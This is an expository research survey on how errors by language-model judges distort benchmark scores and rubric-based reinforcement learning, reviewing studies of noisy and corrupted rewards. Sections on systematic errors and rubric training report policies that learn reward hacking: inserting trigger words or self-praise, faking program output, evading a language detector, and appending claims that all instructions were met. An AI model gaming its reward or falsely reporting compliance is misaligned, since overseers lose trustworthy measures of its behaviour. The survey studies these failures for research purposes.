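Arawjo advises at least 30 labelled cases for each model or prompt being compared and sets 15 as the minimum. One demonstration with simulated data uses that minimum to compare two versions of a tool that gives feedback on practice interviews, one of them instructed to write plainly. A judge scores 60 outputs from each version against 25 style rules. Plain writing truly improves the score by 1.5 points, but the judge rewards length and the plain outputs are shorter, so it scores the plain version 0.08 points lower. The judge's agreement with the human labels still looks excellent, at 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Correcting the scores with 15 labelled outputs from each version gives the plain version a lead of 1.43 points (0.53 to 2.32).

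Detecting a gap like the one between A and B takes far more labels. If all verdicts and labels are independent, it takes about 3,200 human labels per model, the same number as for a perfect judge, or about 1,400 with PPI++ and unlimited judge verdicts. Even at 1,400 per model, a leaderboard of 12 models needs nearly 17,000 labels. Labelling the same criteria for every model, which Arawjo's paired tests require, should reduce the number because some prompts are hard for all the models.

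Evaluators must also draw the sample at random, not just from the cases on which judges disagree. RubricEval kept only disputed criteria, so its error rates would give the wrong correction for an ordinary benchmark. Arawjo warns against adjusting the judge's prompt on the labelled sample, since the judge would then look more accurate there than elsewhere. Labellers shouldn't see the judge's verdict before they label. The form used in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed it, which, as the paper acknowledges, pulls the labels towards the judge's answer.

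### Grouped verdicts

The formulas above ignore the correlation between verdicts on the same response. Broska and Howes (2026), in *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference*, adapted PPI++ to grouped data. They tested it by estimating how often the prime minister was on screen in Japanese television news, using 67,062 frames from 2,266 broadcasts and face-recognition software in place of an LLM judge. Ordinary 95% PPI++ intervals contained the true value in only 25% to 54% of repetitions. Intervals that allowed for grouping contained it in 93% to 95%, except in one setting with few labelled broadcasts, where the figure was 88%.

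Where people placed the labels also affected the error. When they labelled 5% of the frames, labelling whole broadcasts nearly doubled the typical error compared with spreading the labels across all broadcasts. When they labelled half the frames, the difference was at most 7%.

If rubrics behave the same way, which none of these studies tested, it is better to label one criterion in each of 200 responses than all ten criteria in 20. With a correlation of 0.2 between labels on the same response, the 200 labels from 20 complete responses would give about as much information as 71 independent labels. But a labeller who has already read a long report can judge a second criterion quickly, and Broska and Howes leave this difference in labelling time out of their formulas.

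### Error rates that differ by criterion

Zhu recommends reporting a judge's false-positive and false-negative rates for each checklist item, with intervals that account for several verdicts on the same question. Lee and colleagues suggest, as future work, correcting scores separately for groups of cases, such as short and long responses, and then combining the results. The idea also extends to types of criteria.

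Correcting each type of criterion separately would solve the A and B problem if the judge is more lenient on tone (30% false positives) than on formatting (10%) and all of B's failures are in tone. If half of the criteria are of each type, B meets 100% of the formatting criteria and 56% of the tone criteria. The judge passes 95% and 66.4%. Correcting each figure with the error rates for its type recovers 100% and 56%, which average to the true 78%. One labelled sample could then serve both models, because the judge's error rates within each type are the same for both. Separate correction would not help if the judge simply favoured B's style.

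Each type of criterion needs its own labels, including enough unmet criteria to estimate specificity. PPI++ works better with small groups. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) used R-Judge, a benchmark for judging the safety of agents, to test a version that corrects each application area separately. The judge's uncorrected score was about 13 points off. The grouped version gave the narrowest valid interval. Its 90% interval and those of two related methods were 16% to 20% narrower than the interval from labels alone. The equivalent for a rubric would be grouping by type of criterion, which the paper doesn't test.

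### Weights and all-or-nothing scores

When criteria are weighted, PPI++ can treat each response as the unit of analysis. People label every criterion of a sampled response, and the evaluator calculates one score from their labels and another from the judge's verdicts. Both scores then include the weights and penalties. Chen and colleagues show that PPI++ remains valid for numerical scores, though it is no longer always the most precise method, and Arawjo's 25-rule example corrects total scores in this way. Rogan–Gladen would need weighted error rates, or separate ones for heavy and light criteria, though this is an inference from its formula.

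All-or-nothing scores need labels for whole responses as well, because a single unlabelled criterion leaves the true score unknown unless another has already failed. None of these papers works through this case, but the earlier models C and D show what would go wrong if labels from one model's responses were used to correct both. The judge wrongly passes far more of D's imperfect responses than of C's. Correcting D with pass rates measured on C's responses gives it 56% instead of its true 45%, which puts it ahead of C's 50%. So equal error rates on single criteria would justify sharing labels for a fraction-satisfied score, but not for an all-or-nothing score.

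Applying PPI++ with human labels of each model's own responses avoids that error but requires more labelling. Labelling 200 responses against a six-criterion rubric takes up to 1,200 human decisions per model, somewhat fewer if labellers stop at the first unmet criterion.

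## Training with deliberately corrupted rewards

Researchers can use a labelled sample to correct a benchmark score after the judging is finished, but not to undo the effect of wrong verdicts on a model already trained on them. To measure this effect, they start with a reward they trust, such as unit tests for code, corrupt it in a known way, train a model on it and compare that model with one trained on the clean reward.

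### One false positive among eight equal emails

In GRPO, the policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and a formula turns each response's reward r into an advantage:

advantage = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to its size.

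Subtracting the average removes any error that changes every reward by the same amount. Suppose the policy writes eight emails for the landlord and misplaces the phone number in all of them. If the judge credits the number every time, all eight rewards and their average rise equally, so the advantages don't change. This works only because all eight emails made the same mistake. If four had correctly put the number on the last line and the judge still credited all eight, the rewards wouldn't reflect the difference, and the policy would learn nothing about that criterion.

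If the eight emails are equally good but the judge wrongly credits the phone number in one of them, that email's reward rises by some amount d. Its reward is then 7d/8 above the group's average, the others are d/8 below it, and the standard deviation is 0.33d. Dividing by the standard deviation gives an advantage of 2.65 for the wrongly credited email and −0.38 for each of the other seven, whereas correct verdicts would have given all eight an advantage of zero. An advantage of 2.65 is the highest possible in a group of eight. Because d cancels, a false positive on a criterion worth 1% of the rubric has the same effect as one on a criterion worth half of it.

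The effect is much weaker when the responses deserve different scores. If four emails deserve 1.0 and four deserve 0.5, a false positive that adds 0.05 to one weaker email's score raises its advantage only from −1.00 to −0.84.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of reward errors, describes variants of GRPO that change this calculation. Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so the advantage of the email with the false positive is 7d/8, or 0.15 if the phone number is worth a sixth of the rubric and 0.009 if it is worth 1%. DAPO keeps the division but discards groups in which all rewards are equal. It would discard the eight emails if every verdict were correct, but a single false positive would keep them in training.

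### Random errors and the speed of learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random errors do to GRPO when each response is simply right or wrong. A right response earns an average reward equal to the judge's sensitivity, and a wrong one earns 1 − specificity. The difference is J, which GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ:

average advantage of right responses − average advantage of wrong ones = J / σ

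This is the same J that shrinks the gap between two models on a benchmark. Write e for the probability that the policy answers wrongly and η for the learning rate. In the simplest case,

rate of change of e = −η × (J / σ) × [e × (1 − e)]²

If J is positive, e falls towards zero, even with a poor judge. If J is zero, the policy stops improving, and if J is negative, it gets worse until it is always wrong. Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors with a positive J affect the rate of learning but not its "fate".

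The speed is only roughly proportional to J because errors also change σ. A judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.75 (J = 0.5) halves the speed when the policy is right half the time, but cuts it to about a third when the policy is right 90% of the time.

Many training runs also penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point. Rad and colleagues show that such a run settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and that a lower J leaves the policy with a higher final error rate. In these runs, random errors lower the policy's final accuracy as well as slowing its training.

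Their experiments used Python problems and no such penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 problems, with eight responses per problem, and randomly flipped the results of the test suites. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 validation problems on the first attempt. After two passes through the training problems, the averages over five runs were:

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved |
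|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changed at J = 0, as predicted. When training stopped after 1,410 steps, the J = 0.7 model was still 2.2 points behind the clean one, so it is unclear whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up.

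At J = 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives, as the formula predicts for a policy that is usually wrong. With 87% of responses wrong, J/σ is about 1.6 for a judge that makes only false negatives and 0.7 for one that makes only false positives. Rad and colleagues instead link the result to the last phase of training, but by their own analysis of that phase, the judge that makes only false positives should do better. By the same formula, false negatives should do more damage on a criterion that most responses already meet.

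This analysis uses the J of the whole reward, which can be lower than the J for single criteria. The judge in the running example has a J of 0.75 on single criteria. Under all-or-nothing scoring, its J for distinguishing a perfect response from one that fails a single criterion is 0.58 with six criteria and 0.28 with 20.

Other experiments show that J doesn't determine the outcome even when errors are random. Gupta and Joshi cite work by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% after clean training. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when only 30% were flipped, although J was higher, at 0.4. In another study in the survey, by El Mansouri and colleagues, random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. That study used the penalty for moving away from the starting point but left out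 a standard limit on the size of each update. A short test suggested that restoring the limit would recover about 6 points.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Unlike random errors, systematic errors can become more or less frequent during training, because the policy may learn to write responses that cause or avoid them. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of error on sums that a program can mark correctly, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The researchers added one kind of error at a time to the program's verdicts and trained two models with DAPO for 500 steps. The table shows how many of 500 new sums each model got right after training, averaged over 16 attempts.

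| Error in the reward | Qwen3 1.7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response with a certain polite opening | 64.3% | 54.3% |
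| Accepts any response with a certain programming word | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues describe the effect of random errors as a delay. That description fits the Qwen results well, but OLMo still ended 13.5 points below the clean run when the program randomly rejected half of the correct answers.

Systematic false negatives did little harm where the policy could avoid them. In an extreme test, the program rejected every correct answer written in English, so almost no response earned a reward at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add filler that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both then improved at arithmetic. If a judge rejects every answer on some topic, however, the policy can't avoid the errors and has nothing to learn from on that topic.

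Systematic false positives stopped the model from learning in two ways. The program that accepted near misses was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. Nearly all responses in a group then had the same reward and an advantage of zero, so the model stopped improving. The programming word did more damage because the model began to write code-like text and then make up the output. Those responses earned full reward, and the model lost the ability to do the sums.

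Egashira and colleagues propose the *conditional advantage* to predict which of the two will happen. It is the average advantage that responses containing the trigger would have under correct rewards. They tested about 60 three-word phrases as triggers, with one training run each. Phrases that were common at the start and had a negative conditional advantage tended to cause collapse. Those with a positive one tended to cause a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage usually died out before the policy could exploit them. Two phrases had almost the same conditional advantage, −0.13 and −0.14, but the one that appeared in 12.8% of initial responses left the model with 2% of its answers correct, while the one that appeared in 5.9% left it with 89%.

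The error rate at the start of training is a poor guide to how well the trained model will perform. The program made fewer errors at first when it accepted near misses only above the correct answer, or only below it, than when it accepted both. But the models trained with the one-sided rule were worse, probably because it pushed all their answers in the same direction.

The trigger's reliability also mattered. When the programming word earned false credit 80% of the time instead of always, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, where a wrong answer with the word earned 0.5 on average and a correct answer earned 1, the models didn't exploit it.

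Using the error-free program for some training steps also helped. One step in ten was mostly enough to turn a plateau into a delay in learning, but preventing collapse required one step in two. In both cases, the models usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

The broad pattern was the same with Dr. GRPO and with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, but it depended on what the policy was likely to write. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never produced the programming word during training, so the error involving that word had no effect on it.

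These calculations use one reward per answer. With a rubric, a policy that earned false credit on one criterion could still gain reward by meeting the others, so a plateau on that criterion would not necessarily stop all learning. Egashira and colleagues left rubric rewards for future work.

### Two papers that seem to disagree

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) and *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) were published within weeks of each other and reached conflicting conclusions. Much of the disagreement comes from the kind of error each paper used in its experiments.

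Plesner and colleagues trained models on short Python problems with three tests each, which they compare to a rubric with three criteria. The policy wrote 16 programs per problem. They flipped 10% of the test results in four ways, and measured the average share of tests passed on 90 validation problems, less a small penalty for responses without a code block:

| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
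|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean rewards) | 88.4 | 88.4 |
| All results for all 16 programs | 88.3 | 89.5 |
| One test's results for all 16 programs | 88.1 | 86.9 |
| All three results for one program | 86.3 | 83.5 |
| Each result separately | 85.2 | 86.4 |

J is 0.8 in every corrupted row, but the scores differ by several points. Most rows are based on one or two runs per model, so their exact order is uncertain.

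Flipping a whole group reverses all its advantages. At a flip rate of f, the average advantage is (1 − 2f) times the correct one. At 10%, the policy trains on nine groups with correct advantages for every group with reversed ones. If all 16 programs in a group are equally good, flipping the whole group has no effect because the rewards stay equal. When the 48 results in each group are flipped separately, also at 10%, more than 99% of groups contain at least one error. An error in a group of equally good programs creates advantages where there should be none, as in the landlord's eight emails.

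Plesner and colleagues tested higher rates only for whole-group flips, the least harmful kind for Qwen. Near the end of training, Qwen's score was within 1 point of the clean run's at rates up to 20% and 2 points lower at 30%. The 95% interval for the difference at 20% was from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better. At 40%, the best score during training was 8 points below the clean run's. They write that these results "do not establish a general tolerance threshold". In a small test on multiple-choice science questions, with one run per setting, scores also barely fell at 5% and 30%.

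They also replaced the tests with a language model judge that predicted whether each test would pass. The judge's errors were not random. Qwen3 8B ended at 86.9 when trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70.4 early in training and fell to 65.2, while the judge's rewards kept rising.

Zhu and Kang tested the effect of errors in the answer key for mathematics training. In a supposedly wrong key from an earlier study, they found that at least 16% of the answers were correct. That study was one of several reporting that models learn almost as well from wrong answers as from right ones. Zhu and Kang removed the problems with correct answers and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769, all with wrong answers. The model scored 8.5 to 10 points lower on three sets of mathematics tests than it did after training with a clean key. It did no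 better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

The model had produced the wrong answers itself, so it was already likely to give them. With these answers as the key, it earned more than twice the average reward during training that it earned with the correct key. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop". Training the model on random numbers, which it was unlikely to give as answers, also did harm, leaving it 7 to 28 points below where it started.

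A wrong key also repeats its error, rejecting the correct answer and rewarding the same wrong one every time the policy returns to the problem. Random flips are drawn again each time and tend to average out. With a wrong key, sensitivity on that problem is 0 and J is negative, even if J over the whole dataset is positive. This explains why methods designed for random errors didn't help. With half of the key wrong, Zhu and Kang tried five alternatives to plain GRPO, including Dr. GRPO, DAPO and a correction given the true error rates, and all ended 3 to 7 points below clean training.

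At similar error rates, the two papers' results are closer than their titles suggest. Zhu and Kang found a loss of about 1.5 points when 10% of the answer key was wrong. Plesner and colleagues found losses of about 3 points when they flipped 10% of results individually, and almost none when they flipped whole groups.

Zhu and Kang's other experiment used mistakes made by people. They took 600 examples, each a question paired with a database query, and corrected the 62% that contained errors. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 6 to 12 points less accurate after training on the original examples than after training on the corrected ones.

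### Corrupted rubric verdicts

A rubric judge's errors probably resemble those of a wrong answer key more than random errors made afresh each time. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, had GPT-5.5 judge the same responses three times, and two verdicts on the same criterion disagreed about 5% of the time. If the errors were independent each time, that disagreement rate would mean the judge was wrong on fewer than 3% of criteria, well below the error rates in most audits. Most of a judge's errors must therefore recur when it judges the same response again. In training, the policy writes a new response each time it sees a prompt, so an error caused by one accidental phrase may disappear, but one caused by a habit of the policy will recur.

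Even that 5% matters within a group, because GRPO compares individual responses that are often nearly equal. In the same test, re-judging two responses that had received different rewards kept their order only 71% of the time.

Yazdani and colleagues then flipped verdicts on purpose and measured how far the GRPO advantages moved. They compared the advantages before and after with cosine similarity, which is 100% if the direction is unchanged and 0% if the two are unrelated. These are the results for the fraction-satisfied reward on four rubric datasets, with all the flips on a fixed 30% of the criteria:

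| Corruption level | Medical | Science | RaR Science | RubricBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 62% | 52% | 61% |
| 20% | 50% | 43% | 35% | 36% |
| 30% | 31% | 26% | 21% | 25% |

The corruption level appears to be a percentage of all verdicts, not just those on the affected criteria, so at 20% about two thirds of the verdicts on the affected criteria are wrong and J for those criteria is negative.

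One reason for the steep fall is that between 52% and 81% of the criteria received the same verdict for every response in a group. With clean verdicts, these criteria have no effect on the advantages, but flipping a single verdict makes a criterion favor some responses over others that should have scored the same on it.

Yazdani and colleagues also compared flips concentrated on 30% of the criteria with the same number spread evenly over all of them. For the even spread, they report only the difference in similarity between the fraction-satisfied reward and a reward that estimates how informative each criterion is. At a level of 20%, the second reward was 5.1 points closer to the clean advantages than the fraction-satisfied reward when the flips were concentrated, but 0.8 points further away when they were spread evenly. It can discount a few unreliable criteria, but none stand out when the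 flips are spread evenly. It was also 1.2 points further away when the added errors favoured longer responses. Such errors raise many verdicts on the same response together, as real quality would.

No model was trained on these corrupted verdicts, and similarity in one step doesn't directly predict the final score. Whole-group flips at a rate of 20% would give an average similarity of 60%, yet Plesner and colleagues' model ended within a point of the clean run. However, their flips changed each time training returned to a prompt. Errors can't average out if the judge is wrong about the same criteria throughout training.

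### A judge with an added preference

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B models on a corrupted rubric reward. They used instruction-following prompts from VerInstruct and medical prompts from HealthBench. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B scored each response against the rubric. A second copy checked for one feature unrelated to the rubric and added 0.5 to the reward if it was present. The features were certain words, a blessing, praise of the response itself and a particular layout.

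Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. The reward with the bonus kept rising, while the rubric score levelled off or fell. The other two runs, with the blessing on VerInstruct and the layout on HealthBench, showed no hacking, perhaps because the policy rarely produced those features. Wang and colleagues then tested the models on a benchmark close to each training task:

| Model | Instruction following | HealthBench |
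|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Trained without a bonus | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Bonus for a layout | 27.3 | no hacking |
| Bonus for a blessing | no hacking | 43.2 |

All three hacked models scored lower on instruction following after training than before. On HealthBench, two of the three improved a little, but less than the model trained without a bonus.

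The bonus of 0.5 is much larger than the effect of a single wrong verdict, even on a rubric as short as the landlord's. A judge would have to wrongly credit many criteria, all for the same reason, to raise a score that much. The rubric score used as the clean reference also comes from a language model, so it has errors too.

The timing of the hacking fits the findings from arithmetic. Wang and colleagues measured how often each feature appeared in good and bad responses during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. An odds ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good responses. Hacking began earlier for features with higher ratios. On VerInstruct, it began at step 116 for the feature with a ratio of 1.09, at step 301 for 0.86 and at step 478 for 0.53. On HealthBench, it began at steps 68, 91 and 460 for ratios of 1.02, 0.91 and 0.57. A feature that accompanies good responses becomes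 more common as the policy improves, so the policy encounters the bonus sooner.

How fast hacking then grew seems to depend on how easily the policy could produce the feature. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B for each feature directly, it succeeded at least 95% of the time with the words, the blessing and the self-praise, but only 66% of the time with the layout. Within 100 steps of the start of hacking, the use of every feature except the layout had risen by at least 40%.

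## What happened in training runs scored by rubric judges

In ordinary training runs, errors in the reward come from the judge rather than being added deliberately, and the policy may or may not learn to exploit them. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the same model with a weak judge and with a strong one, then had a panel of more capable models judge the results.

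### One policy, two judges

Four runs trained the policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on either 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts, each with its own weighted rubric. The policy wrote 16 responses to every prompt, and the judge checked each response against the whole rubric in a single call. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that the judge marked as met. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini and the strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B. The runs otherwise used the same settings.

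The panel was GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues compared each judge's verdicts with the panel's majority vote on the untrained model's responses to 1,000 prompts per subject. The last column is a rough estimate from their figures.

| Judge and subject | Agreement | "FP%" | "FN%" | J (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% | 0.63 |
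| Weak, science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% | 0.57 |
| Strong, medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% | 0.82 |
| Strong, science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% | 0.84 |

The paper calls "FP%" and "FN%" false-positive and false-negative rates, but they are shares of all verdicts, since they and agreement add up to 100%. They therefore can't be used directly to calculate J. For the weak judge in medicine, subtracting both from 1 gives 0.83, which is the agreement figure.

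Calculating J requires the share of criteria that the responses met. The estimates use an assumed share of 30%, because the panel's score for the untrained model was about 25% in medicine and 30% in science. In medicine, the weak judge's sensitivity is then 1 − 6.8/30, or 77%, and its specificity is 1 − 10.3/70, or 85%. Assuming 25% instead would lower J by at most 0.04.

The policy stopped improving partway through training. If the weak judge's errors had been random, a J of about 0.6 should have slowed the improvement without stopping it.

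### Credit that the panel rejects

Mahmoud and colleagues tested the policy on 300 prompts per subject every 25 training steps. A criterion is *newly credited* if the training judge credits it at one checkpoint but didn't at the checkpoint before. They then define

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose at step 125 the judge newly credits the landlord's email with an apology (4 points) and a phone number on the last line (5 points). If every panel judge rejects the phone number and at least one accepts the apology, the exploitation rate is 5/9, or 56%.

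| Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

During training with the weak judge, the panel's score in medicine rose from 24.6% to 37.9% by step 250, then fell to 36.0% by step 450. In science it rose from 30.2% to 35.7% and ended at 35.3%. The weak judge's scores kept rising in both subjects. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, earned higher panel scores in medicine, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

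The trend in the exploitation rate is more informative than its level. A policy that learns nothing still writes a somewhat different response each time, so an imperfect judge will newly credit some unmet criteria by chance. By the estimate used for J, about 15% of the strong judge's credits in medicine and 17% in science were already wrong before training, so much of that judge's exploitation rate could be ordinary error that the policy never learned to exploit.

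The rate can also rise because real improvements have become rarer, so that false credits make up a larger share of new credits. That can't fully explain the increase for the weak judge, because its scores kept rising while the panel's fell.

The panel's verdicts come from models, and Mahmoud and colleagues don't treat them as the truth. Medical and science experts labelled about 3,200 verdicts per subject. Against those labels, the panel members scored between 79 and 81 on macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for met and unmet criteria), and the strong judge scored 80 in both subjects. The weak judge scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science, so a difference of about five points on a fixed test accompanied very different training results. Each configuration had only one training run, so the variation between runs is unknown.

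### The same runs on HealthBench

HealthBench uses rubrics that the policy had not trained on. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the two medical runs scored as follows on 1,000 conversations:

| Training step | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 50 | 24.5 | 24.5 |
| 200 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 350 | 28.5 | 31.9 |
| 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

Judge quality made no visible difference for the first 50 steps. The run with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost 19% of its gain, calculated from the paper's scores (the paper reports a quarter). The run with the strong judge kept improving until step 350 and lost little afterwards.

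Even so, the policy trained with the weak judge finished 6.3 points above the untrained model, about 60% of the gain from training with the strong judge. Stopping at step 200 would have raised the gain to 7.8 points, but the weak judge's scores didn't indicate that training should stop there.

### What the judges wrongly credited

GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence diagnosis of each of the 53,447 wrong credits in the four runs, and a smaller model sorted the diagnoses. They fall into three groups of similar size, illustrated here with the landlord's rubric:

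- *Partly met criteria* (36.0%): the judge credits "gives both hours" although the email gives only the starting time.
- *Implied content* (34.6%): it credits "advises filling a jug" because the email tells tenants to plan ahead.
- *Loose matching* (29.4%): it credits "apologises" because the email thanks tenants for their patience.

The first kind persisted even though the judges were told to credit a criterion with several parts only if the response met all of them.

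The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training. The policy apparently wrote more text that triggered mistakes the judge was already making, rather than learning a new trick like the programming word in the arithmetic experiments. In medicine, its responses became 4.1 times as long under the weak judge and 2.8 times as long under the strong one. Longer responses may give a judge more loosely related material to accept, though Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether length caused wrong credits.

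### Detecting the plateau without a judge

Running a three-model panel at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a diagnostic, the *self-internalization gap*, that uses only the policy's own probabilities:

1. Put the rubric in the policy's prompt and have it write ten responses to each test prompt.
2. Calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy gives these responses with the rubric in its prompt.
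3. Calculate the same average without the rubric.
4. Subtract the first average from the second.

The result is normally negative. It moves towards zero as the policy becomes more likely to write, without seeing the rubric, what it would have written after reading it. It therefore measures how much of the rubric's content the policy has learned to supply unprompted. When the untrained model could read the criteria, it scored 75% in medicine and 65% in science, far above any trained policy that couldn't.

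Within each run, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and it came closest to zero within 100 steps of that score's peak. Under the weak judge, the training reward peaked at or near the end of the run, so it was useless for deciding when to stop. Early stopping would have gained little in these runs, though. For the three policy sizes in medicine, the panel score at the end of training was 0.45 to 1.81 points below its peak.

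The diagnostic also relies on the rubric being right. If the rubric rewards the wrong things, a policy can close the gap by learning to do them.

### When better verdicts don't help

Something like this seems to have happened under the strong judge. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare the trained medical policy's responses with the untrained model's, once with the rubric and once without it. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what changed:

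| Quality | Untrained | Trained with the strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

This reversal comes from what the rubrics leave out, not from wrong verdicts. The panel itself found that the trained policy did better on the rubric, so a judge that always agreed with the panel would still have rewarded the change. The landlord's email shows the same gap, since it meets every criterion but gives the wrong day.

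About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewards the presence of something, such as a fact, a list or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% rewards the absence of errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of presence criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues note that these are correlations, and they didn't train a model on rebalanced rubrics to see whether the decline would disappear.

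The decline was much smaller on HealthBench, where 22.5% of the weight concerns absence. The trained policy's overall rating without the rubric was 4.41, compared with 4.64 for the untrained model.

A better judge still limited the decline. With the strong judge, the overall rating fell by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine, and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science. These ratings come from GPT-5.4 alone. But even in science, the policy trained with the strong judge won only 37.6% of comparisons with the untrained model.

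However, the judges without a rubric were not neutral, because their instructions told them to count false claims and to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. The experiment shows that scoring by the rubrics and scoring by a general standard of quality give different results. Because Mahmoud and colleagues didn't ask people which responses they preferred, it doesn't show how often patients or doctors would agree with the general standard.

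### Training a judge for instruction following

The criteria in instruction-following rubrics come from the user's own request, so they should leave out less of what matters, but the judge can still misjudge whether a response meets them. He et al. found that Llama 4 Maverick, used as a judge without further training, reached an F1 of only 0.515 against human labels. Training it to imitate human verdicts and explanations on about 5,000 prompts raised F1 to 0.656. Reinforcement learning on about 14,000 more prompts, which rewarded agreement with human verdicts, then raised it to 0.728, about the same as o3-mini's 0.723.

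The paper supports its claim that the trained judge was harder to exploit with an example, but gives no benchmark scores for a policy trained with the untrained judge. The prompt asks for a party invitation with exactly five exclamation marks. The policy trained with the untrained judge wrote an invitation, miscounted its exclamation marks, and then rewrote it repeatedly. The policy trained with the trained judge wrote one clean invitation, but it contains ten exclamation marks, so it still fails the criterion.

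Early policies also misled the judge by adding claims such as "all instructions are followed". He and colleagues added two criteria to every rubric, one against odd additions such as lengthy self-evaluation and one against responses that break off mid-sentence. They report that this solved the problem in their experiments, but their evidence is again an example. Without the added criteria, a policy asked for children's jokes followed each joke with a note explaining which requirements it met.

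### The mix of requirements matters

A judge's accuracy on a fixed test can mislead if the test and the training prompts contain different kinds of requirement. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VerIF*, compared ways of checking instructions, first on a fixed test and then in GRPO training. Code can check requirements about length, format and keywords. A language model, QwQ-32B, can check requirements about style and content. On the fixed test, each method had to pick which of two responses followed an instruction better:

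| Method | Length, format and keywords | Style and content | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 60.6% | 13.2% | 48.6% |
| QwQ-32B only | 31.5% | 48.1% | 37.4% |
| Both | 61.3% | 48.1% | 58.1% |

By overall accuracy, code alone beats the language model alone. Training reversed that order. The policy was a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had learned from example responses but had not yet had reinforcement learning. Its scores on three instruction-following benchmarks were:

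| Reward | IFEval | Multi-IF | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63 |
| Code only | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59 |
| QwQ-32B only | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70 |
| Both | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72 |

Training with code checks alone lowered the CFBench score. Peng and colleagues note that about 78% of the requirements in their training data concern style or content, which code alone does not check. Weighting the fixed-test results by the mix of requirements in the training data gives accuracies of about 24% for code, 44% for QwQ-32B and 51% for the two combined. This order matches the training results, but it was not visible in the fixed test's overall average.

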